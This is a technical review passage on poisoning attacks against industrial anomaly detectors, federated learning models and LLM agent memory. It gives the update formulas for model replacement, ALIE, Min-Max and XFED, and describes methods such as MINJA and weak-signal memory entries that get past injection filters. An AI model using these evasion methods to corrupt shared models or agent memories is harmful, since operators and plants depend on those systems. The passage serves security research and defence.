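The attacker in their study could falsify a sensor's readings but could not change the archive. New data entered training only if they raised no alarm. The attacker therefore had to change the readings gradually, as in the tank example, and avoid causing false alarms during normal operation. To test the worst case, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained.

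Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the SWaT attacks and failed with all ten at full strength. When they made the false readings less extreme, they succeeded with four. One of these four needed no poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold made it detectable again. The other three failed once the detector monitored two more related signals. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate. They suggest this is partly because physical laws link the sensors, so a false water level also has to fit the measured flow.

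A year later, the same group got a very different result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They used seven of the ten attacks and hid each one in at least one setting. They tested each attack against detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 records, giving 28 combinations. A simple method that moves the readings step by step towards the attack succeeded in 25 combinations, while a more elaborate method that calculates how each false reading will affect training succeeded in 20.

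The results differ most for two attacks on the same tank. In 2020, poisoning failed when the detector monitored four particular signals. In 2021, it succeeded with the same four signals. With the shortest sequences, it needed only one or two poisoning samples, each a stretch of false readings.

Neither paper isolates the cause, but the attack data probably account for much of the difference. In 2020, the researchers used the recorded attacks, in which many readings were far outside the normal range. In 2021, they imitated the attacks by taking recordings of normal operation and changing one sensor's values by no more than the width of its normal range. The other sensors' readings therefore don't show the reaction they would in a working plant, where the controller would act on the false value and change the process.

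In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with working controllers that respond to sensor readings. A false reading makes the controllers adjust valves, which changes many other readings and can shut the plant down before the attacker is ready. The researchers had to train one additional model to predict these reactions and another to predict shutdowns.

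With this help, they poisoned the detector for all four attacks they had designed, using between 4 and 11 poisoning samples. Each attack forced a safety shutdown. After poisoning, three of the attacks triggered no alarm, and the fourth triggered alarms only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The reactions of a working plant thus made poisoning harder but did not prevent it. Poisoning also succeeded in most settings on two other water datasets, one from a simulated distribution network and one from a physical testbed.

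These attacks depended on knowledge of the detector. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide an attack from a convolutional network, a different type of model, in all 70 settings. Changing the training algorithm gave much less protection. According to the paper's results table, poison that worked in 16 settings still worked in 13 of them with one alternative algorithm and in 9 with another. In a federation, an attacker inside a client can see the shared model, so they already have much of this knowledge.

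The attacker's time is also limited. In the 2021 study's tests on artificial signals, the attack often needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues note that an operator is more likely to notice a long attack, and that normal changes in the process can make the poison ineffective.

In the same paper, the researchers tested three ways to make poisoning harder. The first was to lower the alarm threshold, which they could reduce from 0.2 to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms. The second was to examine longer sequences of readings, which lowered the average F1 score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths side by side. On an artificial signal, poisoning one of them took 5 or 8 samples, while poisoning both at once took 62, so the second detector delayed the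 attack but did not prevent it.

The retraining studies and the 2026 benchmark differ mainly in how false data enter training. In the benchmark, attack records went into the archive unchecked. In the retraining studies, new data that raised an alarm were excluded, so the attacker had to proceed in small steps. Excluding such data from retraining therefore gives a plant some protection, but not against an attacker who can write to the historian. The filter also weakens as the detector's baseline for normal data shifts. A check against physical laws, such as whether a tank's level matches its flows, would not shift with that baseline.

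### From one detector to a shared model

The experiments so far involved one plant and one detector. If the detector belongs to a federation, its training also affects the update that the plant sends to the other plants.

Early work on this problem concerned the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday and industrial devices with a network connection. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) considered clients such as home security gateways. Each gateway trains a detection model on the traffic of the devices in its network and sends the model to the aggregator. This allows exposure poisoning, because an attacker who hijacks a camera can contribute training data through the camera's traffic without breaking into the gateway. An attacker could do the same to a detector in a factory through a compromised machine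 on its network. A later study, *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, examined federations that combine updates in several stages.

In the experiment most relevant to factories, Liu, Lv and colleagues (*PoiCGAN*, 2026) attacked federated models that classify images of steel-surface defects, power-line faults and material textures. Their attack trains an image generator to produce pictures that resemble one class but carry the label of another. Compromised clients train on these pictures, and their updates cause the shared model to confuse the two classes while it remains fairly accurate on the rest.

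The simulated federation had 20 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the base setting, 40% of the clients were compromised. Training lasted 200 rounds, and from round 50 onwards the compromised clients trained only on poisoned images. They did not enlarge their updates. The researchers also tested enlarged updates, which raised the attack success rate but reduced accuracy considerably.

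The attack success rate averaged 84% over the three datasets. In the same comparison, three earlier attacks, including ordinary label flipping, averaged between 53% and 68%. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 84% as the margin over these attacks, when the actual margin was 16 to 31 percentage points. The power-line result is imprecise because its test set contains only 20 to 33 images for each group of faults, so a single image changes the success rate by three to five percentage points.

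Average accuracy fell from 94% to 85%. The earlier attacks caused larger losses, averaging more than 20 points, and Liu and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy. But the error rate more than doubled, and a plant that regularly tested the model on its own reliable images would probably notice. Some of these errors are the confusions that the attack is meant to cause.

The practical harm would depend on which classes the model confuses. All the classes in the steel and power-line datasets are faults, so the attack made the model mistake one fault for another. None of the tests measured whether the model could be made to pass a faulty part as sound. Confusing two faults could still matter if, for example, a plant repairs parts with one fault and scraps parts with the other.

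Liu and colleagues also tested the attack against three published defences, each on one dataset. Its success rate stayed between 56.5% and 75%, while the rates for earlier attacks mostly fell much lower. The poisoned models were hard to detect because their parameters resembled those of honest clients' models. In the steel test, however, accuracy dropped to 77%, which made the attack noticeable.

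In the 40% setting, the attacker controls eight of the 20 clients, but their influence on the chosen class is larger than this suggests. If every client trains on the same number of images and each honest client's images are spread evenly over six classes, the 12 honest clients together hold two clients' worth of correctly labelled images of the chosen class. The eight compromised clients train only on false examples of it, so 80% of all examples of the class carry the wrong label. This helps to explain why averaging did not dilute the attack here, although it did in *Federated Art Chase* when 64% of the relevant labels were false.

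If only one of the 20 clients were compromised, the same calculation would give 24%. Liu and colleagues found that the success rate on the power-line images rose markedly with the share of compromised clients, so a single client would presumably achieve much less, unless the defect were one that hardly any other plant had recorded.

An attacker would struggle to break into eight independent companies, and 40% is unrealistic for such a federation. That figure is more plausible when the clients are plants of one company that share a remote-access system, or when one contractor labels the images for several clients. In those cases, a single break-in could corrupt the training data at many sites.

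## Manipulated model updates

An attacker who controls a client's training software can edit the update directly instead of poisoning the training data, and can therefore choose the update's size, its direction and how closely it resembles other clients' updates. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors in an image classifier with both methods, and found that editing the updates of 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

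### Replacing the shared model

Averaging shrinks every client's contribution, so an attacker can enlarge an update beforehand by the same factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The attacker starts from the current shared model G, trains a backdoored version X, and submits

L = (n/η) · (X − G) + G

Here n is the number of clients in the federation and η is the server learning rate. If all clients take part and the aggregator averages their models, η is 1 and the factor is n.

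Suppose ten equal plants share a model in which one parameter is 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 2.3. The attacker submits 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. If the other nine plants leave the parameter at 2.0, the average is exactly 2.3. The method assumes that the honest plants' changes roughly cancel out. This assumption is most accurate late in training, when the model has almost stopped improving.

For clients with unequal weights, *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a scaling factor that depends on the attacker's weight. A plant that counts for half of the average has to double its change, and one that counts for a fifth has to multiply it by five.

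Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 100 clients. The server drew ten of them per round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. One compromised client took part in one round and enlarged its model update a hundredfold. The backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on other images did not fall. Poisoned data alone could not plant the backdoor in one round. In a word-prediction model with about 80,000 clients, eight compromised clients achieved an average success rate of 50%, while data poisoning needed at least 400 to do the same.

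An update a hundred times the usual size is easy to spot if the aggregator can look at it. Some systems prevent this with secure aggregation, an encryption method that reveals only the sum of the updates. Where the aggregator does check sizes, the attacker can stay just below the limit and replace the model only in part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained backdoored models to look normal, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

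loss = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures the model's errors on ordinary and backdoored examples, L_ano measures how unusual the model is by the detector's criteria, and α sets their relative weight. The resulting models passed fairly sophisticated checks, partly because honest clients with different data also send models that are quite different from one another.

A manipulated update is easier to hide in a small federation. Among five equal plants, an attacker has to scale up its update only fivefold to replace the shared model, and honest plants with different equipment might also send updates that differ several-fold in size. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic in practice, because the attacker has to strike when training is nearly complete. This timing is difficult for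 a phone that the server seldom selects, but a plant that joins every round can wait until training is almost finished.

### Backdoors built to last

Honest training tends to overwrite a backdoor, and the same paper notes that one planted by a lone client may vanish for this reason. Attackers can slow the process by placing the backdoor in parameters that honest training changes little. In the earlier example, the corrupted parameter mattered only for inputs the honest plants never see, so their training didn't correct it.

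*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks based on this principle. Neurotoxin exploits the parts of the network that change little during training. The edge-case attack targets unusual inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have in their data. In industry, such an input might be the sensor pattern of an emergency restart that most plants have never recorded.

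Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the same pattern. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures. Backdoors in the word-prediction model lasted longer when the triggering sentence was rare. In that model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and of these, each client updates only the ones for words in its own data. Even a weak backdoor triggered by a common phrase worked for more than 20 rounds after a single poisoned round.

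The attacker's training settings also matter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the compromised client learn more slowly than the others, which kept the backdoored model close to the shared one. In the image tests, the backdoor weakened during the next rounds of honest training but later recovered. An operator who tested for it only once, soon after the attack, could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

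### Pushing against the honest direction

An attacker who only wants to make the model worse doesn't need a backdoor and can send updates that undo the honest clients' progress. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* was the first systematic study of such manipulation against robust aggregation, and its method is usually called the Fang attack, after its first author. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Guard*, a proposed defence for industrial devices, give the formula as

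g_m = ḡ − λ · sign(ḡ)

The malicious update is g_m = ḡ − λ sign(ḡ), where ḡ is the average of the honest updates. The sign function replaces each number in ḡ with +1 or −1, and λ sets the size of the shift. If the honest average is +0.10 for one parameter and −0.02 for another, λ = 0.15 gives −0.05 and +0.13, so both parameters move in the wrong direction.

Plain averaging accepts updates with any λ. A robust rule rejects updates that differ too much from the rest, so the attacker searches for a λ that the rule still accepts, which requires knowing the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) report in *Manipulating the Byzantine* that the Fang attack has no noticeable effect if the attacker doesn't know the rule.

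Attacks of this kind can also partly cancel themselves out over time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *PoisonedFL* that earlier methods coordinate the malicious clients within each round but not across rounds. Their own attack pushes in a consistent direction throughout training.

### Staying inside the honest spread

Other attacks avoid detection by sending updates that could plausibly have come from an honest client. The best known is ALIE, short for "A Little Is Enough". For every parameter, it takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest updates and sends

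g_m = μ + z · σ

z is small and may be negative. If the honest plants' changes average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, z = −0.5 gives a change of 0.08, an unremarkable value. The damage has to come from several clients making such shifts in every parameter at once.

Manipulated updates sometimes do no damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried ALIE on a model trained on shopping records, with a robust rule that selects one client's update per round. The attack raised the model's accuracy from 62% to about 80%. They suggest that the small disturbances acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

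They concluded that ALIE is too timid and designed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that go as far as the honest spread allows. Both start from the honest average and move away from it in a harmful direction p, for example exactly opposite to the average:

g_m = ḡ + γ · p

The attacker then looks for the largest γ that keeps the update within a limit. Under Min-Max, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

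max over i of ‖g_m − g_i‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖g_i − g_j‖

Here g_i and g_j are honest updates, and the double bars stand for distance, measured over all parameters together. Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances instead:

Σ_i ‖g_m − g_i‖² ≤ max over i of Σ_j ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The Min-Sum condition is algebraically equivalent to requiring that the malicious update be no farther from the average of the honest updates than the most distant honest update is.

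These limits leave a lot of room in a model with millions of parameters, because honest updates scatter around their average in many different directions. Suppose the most distant one lies three times as far from the average as the average lies from zero. Min-Sum then permits an update of −2ḡ, which is twice as long as the average and points the opposite way. If one plant in five sends this and the other four average ḡ, the model makes (4 − 2)/5 = 0.4 of the honest progress. In the earlier ten-plant example, where an attacker could send nothing larger than the others, the model kept four fifths of that progress.

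Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 50 clients, 20% of them compromised, and seven aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. The attackers did not know the rule or the honest clients' updates. Without an attack, accuracy was between 54% and 68%, depending on the rule. Min-Max lowered accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points across the seven rules, Min-Sum by 29 and ALIE by 17. The effect depended heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, Min-Max lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points under one of the same rules.

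These attacks should do more damage when plants' data differ more, because honest updates then vary more and manipulated ones are harder to pick out. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found larger losses of accuracy when clients' data differed more. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, found smaller losses with shopping records, because the differences had already made the shared model less accurate, leaving less accuracy for an attack to remove.

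### Attackers that do not coordinate

ALIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum all require an estimate of how much honest updates vary. An attacker who cannot see other clients' updates can estimate this from the clean data of several compromised clients, and the estimate is often good enough. Against one robust aggregation rule on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered accuracy by 36.8 points when the attacker knew the rule and the honest updates, and by 31.7 points when the attacker knew neither. But those attackers controlled ten clients, whereas someone who has broken into a single plant has only one honest update and no direct way to measure how much plants differ.

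The XFED attack, published in April 2026, gets around this problem. Each compromised client works alone, using its own data and the shared models it has received so far. It computes its honest update g and then moves it backwards by a distance μ:

g_m = g − μ · g/‖g‖

To choose μ, the client looks at how much the shared model changed in past rounds:

μ = ‖med + λ · mad‖

For each parameter, med is the median of those changes and mad is their median absolute deviation. The latter measures spread and is hardly affected by a few extreme rounds. Mouri and colleagues set λ to 4. They reason that as training settles down, honest updates differ from one another by roughly as much as the shared model moves per round, so a backward step of about that length should not stand out from honest updates.

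In most tests of the XFED attack, 20% of the clients were compromised. Under plain averaging, the attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 81 percentage points across eight experiments. The data most like an industrial sensor feed came from the phones of 30 people, each acting as one client, and the model had to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. Its accuracy was 97% without an attack. With six clients compromised, accuracy fell by 60 points under plain averaging, by 10 to 16 points under three simple robust rules, and by 44 to 56 points under four filters that try to remove suspicious updates. It fell by only 2 points under a defence that compares every update with one computed from a small trusted dataset.

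The abstract's claim that XFED outperforms six existing attacks is too broad. In the phone test, an older attack in which fake clients pull the shared model towards a deliberately poor one lowered the model's score by 90 points under plain averaging. XFED has an advantage mainly against filters. The comparison also probably contains a copying error, because 11 of 12 figures for three earlier attacks are identical in two different experiments.

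Mouri and colleagues argue that coordinating many compromised devices takes substantial resources and is easy to detect, whereas malware spread through a software update could make each device act on its own. Such malware could plausibly reach plants that run the same supplier's client software. They also reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is safe enough for production systems. Their XFED attack removes the need for coordination, but the attacker still has to compromise a large share of the clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for large device populations. On handwritten digits, however, compromising 5% of the clients was enough to defeat five of the defences. A plant that tests new models before using them would almost certainly notice the resulting loss of accuracy, so XFED is better suited to sabotage than to hidden manipulation.

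The table compares what each attack requires.

| Attack | Knowledge of other clients | Knowledge of the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | The number of clients or the attacker's own weight, but not the others' updates | Assumes averaging and uses the server learning rate |
| Opposing updates (Fang) | The average honest update, or an estimate of it | Needed against robust rules |
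| ALIE | The mean and spread of honest updates for each parameter, or estimates | Not needed |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The average honest update and the distances between honest updates, or estimates | Not needed |
| XFED | None | Not needed |

### What survives realistic conditions

Most of these results come from experiments that favour the attacker. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues examined how much of the threat remains under more realistic conditions. They first surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and for five of the industrial platforms it is the only aggregation rule listed. Only three platforms, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, list any rule designed to resist poisoning. Five of the nine industrial platforms also lack secure aggregation, so their aggregators could inspect individual updates. The survey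 covers what the software offers, which may differ from what its users switch on.

Chen and colleagues then built a test framework called TFLlib. Their simulated federation had 100 clients. In each round, the server selected ten at random and combined their updates with FedAvg, with no added defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were compromised, and the server selected them in the same way as the others. In the practical setting, clients had different mixes of data, slower devices trained less, and poor connections prevented some updates from arriving. The ideal setting had equal devices, reliable connections and evenly mixed data, except for one dataset that kept its natural division between clients.

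Random client selection makes a coordinated attack difficult. Many earlier studies assumed that a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with ten of 100 clients drawn per round, an attacker would have to compromise 71 to have at least four selected with 99% probability. Their figure treats the draws as independent, but the server draws ten different clients, so 69 would be enough. With ten compromised clients, four or more would be selected in fewer than 1% of rounds. The chance that one particular client takes part in five successive rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

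The main results concern backdoor attacks. Besides the edge-case attack and Neurotoxin, these include a distributed attack, which splits the trigger among the compromised clients so that each plants one part, and Replace, which is based on model replacement. Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the six datasets. Results varied more in the practical setting.

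| Dataset | Backdoor success in the practical setting | Stability and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | High for several attacks | Success varied widely between rounds |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Depended on the attack | Success varied widely between rounds |
| AGNews (news articles) | High for several attacks | The strongest attacks cost little accuracy |
| IMDB (film reviews) | High for several attacks | The strongest attacks cost little accuracy |
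| Texas100 (hospital records) | Consistently high for the edge-case attack, much lower for the other three | The edge-case attack cost little accuracy, but some attacks were unstable |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | High for the distributed attack at one share of compromised clients, very low for Replace | Ordinary accuracy collapsed where the distributed attack peaked |

Compromising more clients did not always make an attack more successful. Results were most mixed for the two tabular datasets, which resemble industrial records more than photographs or film reviews do. But both consist of yes-or-no entries and have no time series, so they are only a rough guide to sensor data.

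Chen and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of reporting an attack's success in the last round of training, because success can vary between rounds and the last may be a peak. They recommend averaging over the final 10% of rounds and reporting how much success varied and how much the attack reduced ordinary accuracy. By this standard, the distributed attack on shopping records looks much less dangerous, because it stops the model from working, which attracts attention.

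This average over 50 models is a better measure of an attack's reliability, but a plant installs one version, perhaps for months. If that version comes from a round in which the backdoor worked, later rounds don't protect the plant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well in even a single round.

The reassuring results have other limits. Chen and colleagues rule out enlarged updates because these would visibly reduce accuracy, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no such loss. Model replacement depends on enlargement, so the weak results for Replace are little evidence of how the original attack would perform. TFLlib also includes opposing updates, ALIE and Min-Max, but the paper reports no results for them.

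Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success partly to random selection, but the configurations listed for the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections. As described, the experiment measures the effect of heterogeneity, not random selection. This matters for industry because plants are heterogeneous, but the aggregator rarely selects them at random.

### Five plants instead of a hundred devices

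If five plants with equal amounts of data train a model together and all take part in every round, one compromised plant supplies 20% of each average. It is certain to take part in five successive rounds, whereas with a 10% chance of selection per round, the probability would be one in 100,000. The argument that random sampling limits an attacker's influence therefore does not apply. Most of the attack studies assume a 20% share, which an attacker can reach in this federation by breaking into a single plant.

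This argument rests on arithmetic, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested part of it. They repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with a server that randomly selected ten of the 50 clients each round instead of using all 50. Malicious clients made up 20% of participants on average in both cases. Averaged over the seven robust rules, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 32 points when all clients took part and by 11 points with random selection. With a second type of neural network, the losses were 30 and 7 points.

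They explain that under random selection the attacker cannot corrupt the model constantly, because some rounds include hardly any malicious clients. With these numbers, about 35% of rounds would include at most one malicious client. This variation between rounds protects the model, but it shrinks when the server draws many clients at once. Mouri and colleagues simulated 50,000 clients, 20% of them compromised, and drew 500 per round, and the malicious share stayed close to 20%. XFED still lowered accuracy by 61 points under plain averaging.

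The four-client surveillance study by Kaur and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its single compromised client did serious damage through false labels alone, without editing its model update.

A small federation has some advantages for the defender. Its operators know every participant and can examine each update unless encryption hides it. The attacker also has to break into an industrial company, which may be much harder than infecting a phone. If the shared model in a five-member federation suddenly loses 30 points of accuracy, the operators have only five possible sources to check. A hidden backdoor would not cause such a drop, however, so they might never look for its source.

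The smallest federation in the tests of Min-Max, XFED and TFLlib had 30 clients, so the performance of these attacks among five plants has not been measured. A defence that checks each update against the others would have only four honest updates for comparison, from plants whose equipment may differ considerably.

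## False entries in shared memory

Poisoning a text memory can be much easier than editing a client's model updates, which requires breaking into the client's training software. Agents fill their memories with what they find in emails, documents, web pages and users' questions, so anyone who can supply such material can try to plant a false entry.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

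A language model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and any documents it has opened as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in one of those documents, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. The security specialist David Kasabji explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the effect typically ends with the conversation.

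An attacker can poison an agent's memory with a single successful write. The false entry can take effect weeks later, during a task the attacker has no part in. By then, the software presents the entry to the agent as existing knowledge, and the email or document it came from may no longer be available.

A poisoned entry doesn't have to contain an instruction. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish strong-signal attacks, such as text that tells the agent to remember something, from weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary facts or records of past work. In one weak-signal example, a network guide gives a false login address as the standard one, and the agent saves the address because it looks useful.

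Filters built to catch prompt injection miss many poisoned entries. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested detected 84% of strong-signal attacks but only 43% of weak-signal ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports a wider gap for a filter that uses a language model to look for injections, which detected 85% of entries written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts. A filter would need information about a bearing to detect a false temperature limit for it, because the sentence reads the same whether the number is right or wrong.

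### Four routes into a memory

The most obvious route is to write to the store directly. *AgentPoison* (2024), an early study, planted malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base and used an optimisation procedure to find a trigger phrase that would make the search return them. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that such an attacker needs access to the store and must also get the trigger into other people's requests. Access is easier to get in a factory than with a private chat assistant, because dozens of employees and contractors may have permission to write to a maintenance log.

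An attacker can also add false entries by using the agent normally. Many agents save each finished task as an example for later ones, so a user without direct access to the memory store can still add to it by asking questions. A Princeton blog post describes such an attack on Eliza, an agent that handles cryptocurrency and keeps one memory across several chat platforms. The attacker plants a message that looks like a system rule. When another user later makes a normal request, the agent follows the false rule and sends the money to the attacker.

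The third route is through outside material. The attacker sends an email or edits a web page and waits for an agent to process it. Data that other software returns to the agent can also carry false entries.

The fourth route for false entries is the agent's own writing. When a conversation grows too long, the software has the model summarise it and saves the summary. Dash and colleagues found that a false claim repeated in several places tends to survive into the summary, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Some agents also turn finished tasks into reusable procedures. If a procedure with a harmful step runs without an error message, the agent counts the run as confirmation that the procedure works.

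An attacker may not need to supply a false statement. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a security program that learns rules from attacks it has observed. After a real attack, the program writes a rule that blocks similar attacks but also stops the agent from doing legitimate work.

Bad entries also accumulate by accident. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports that when an agent retrieves a record of a similar task, its output tends to resemble the recorded one, so errors in early records compound. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits the same tendency by planting records of successes that never happened. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how even harmless memories from earlier tasks gradually affect an agent's behaviour on unrelated later ones.

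### Poisoning by asking questions

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, is the best-known example of the second route. It assumes that all users share one memory. One test used an agent that searches hospital records. The attacker wanted it to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

The attacker asks ordinary questions about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data are now filed under B. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning, and the software saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then shortens the remark over further questions until it is gone, but the agent still repeats the false reasoning because it copies its earlier records. The last records pair a normal question with false reasoning, and a search returns them when a doctor asks about patient A.

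Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, with nine pairs of targets in each of six set-ups. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a false record, and 76.8% of later test questions led to the false reasoning. The latter rate ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% on the shopping site with GPT-4o. Answers to unrelated questions hardly changed, except on the multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

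These memories were small. For the hospital and shopping agents, the researchers mixed 15 of the attacker's questions with 50 questions from honest users that did not concern the targeted patient, drug or product. Raising the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 lowered the attack success rate from 69% to 31% on one hospital dataset, but the rate stayed above 80% on the other and on the shopping site. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similarly worded, so the search often returns other patients' records instead of the false ones.

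Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that the high success rates came from idealised conditions. They repeated the hospital attack with one pair of patients, two small language models and 50 wordings of the false remark. With an empty memory, the attack success rate was 62% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%.

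The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, and the success rate rose again, to 38% and 27%. The Llama agent had accepted nearly all the false records from the start, but they affected its answers only once it retrieved more of them. The memory can therefore still contain false records when a test finds no wrong answers.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because they used a weaker attack. The attacker asked two to four questions instead of 15, and the saved questions still contained the false remark, which the full MINJA method removes. Their search counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so the remark made the false records a poor match for a normal question.

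The original tests also included honest records. Sunil and colleagues added two correct records about the same patient, which would matter more than millions of records about other people. Similarly, a shared maintenance log would protect a common pump that has hundreds of correct entries better than a rare pump that has none.

They also tried to protect the memory by having a language model give each new entry a trust score. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty. Gemini-2.0-Flash accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were poisoned. The scores reflected the model's confidence in an entry, which was a poor indicator of whether the entry was true.

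### Poisoning through emails and documents

Two studies from the summer of 2026 measured the third route, in which the attacker never talks to the agent. In June, Dash and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Each case places a poisoned item in material that an agent handles during a task, such as a file, web page or email. The researchers check whether the item has reached the agent's memory, then start a new session with a related request and see whether the agent acts on the poisoned item.

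Two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, ran the same language model in the tests. OpenClaw saved the poisoned content in 34% of cases, and 17% of the saved entries influenced the later session. HERMES saved it in 67% of cases, and 65% of those entries had an effect. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES.

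Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The self-spreading notes that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied also did best in files loaded at every start. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison. They did not study memories shared by several users, so their figures describe one agent with one store.

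In July, Torres and colleagues tested office assistants whose memories held five days of simulated emails, meetings and deadlines. In each of 16 scenarios, the assistant received false information by email or calendar invitation. They ran the scenarios on five memory designs with four language models. About 98% of the attacks got the false information into memory, and about 60% changed what the assistant did later.

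The 98% figure reflects the assistants more than the attack, because most of these designs keep nearly everything they process. The two exceptions rewrite material before saving it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, likewise found that only 61% of the poison reached memory in one of the two, Mem0, which has a language model extract facts from each session. The share rose to 77% when the researchers tailored the poison to the memory system.

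ExpeL was the design least likely to act on false entries, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to its treating memories as examples of past attempts instead of facts. Yet ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection in 92% of tests, while three of the other designs almost never did.

The rates in the table have different denominators and are only roughly comparable.

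| Study | How the poison arrives | Poison saved | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Users' questions | 98% of the attacker's questions | 77% of test questions |
| Sunil and colleagues, empty memory | Users' questions | 100% | 53% and 62% of attacks |
| Sunil and colleagues, six correct records | Users' questions | 27% and nearly 100% | 7% and 0% of attacks |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Files, emails, web pages | 34% of attempts | About 5% of attempts |
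| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | Files, emails, web pages | 67% of attempts | About 43% of attempts |
| Torres and colleagues | Emails, calendar invitations | 98% of attempts | About 60% |

### Entries that look harmless when saved

A program that checks new entries can use only the information available at the time of the check. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts poisoned entries into three levels by how much of the harm is visible then. Suppose a company's fan bearings need inspection above 90 °C, and an attacker wants the company's maintenance agent to allow 110 °C without an inspection.

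- At the first level, one record is harmful by itself. It states that the limit is 110 °C, and a comparison with existing records would reveal the contradiction.
- At the second level, several records are harmful only in combination. One says that the fans on line 3 have received heat-resistant bearings, and another says that heat-resistant bearings can run at 110 °C. The second record may even be true.
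- At the third level, a record waits for a trigger. It says that bearing sensors read too high on the day after a restart, and it has no effect until a restart occurs.

Gao and colleagues built 1,227 test cases of these kinds, checked them by hand and ran them on ten language models with three types of memory. Before they added defences, the agent's answer matched the one the attacker wanted 63% of the time on average, and at least 54% of the time for every model.

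| Defence | One harmful record | Harmful combination | Waiting for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language-model judge before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Search that favours reliable sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
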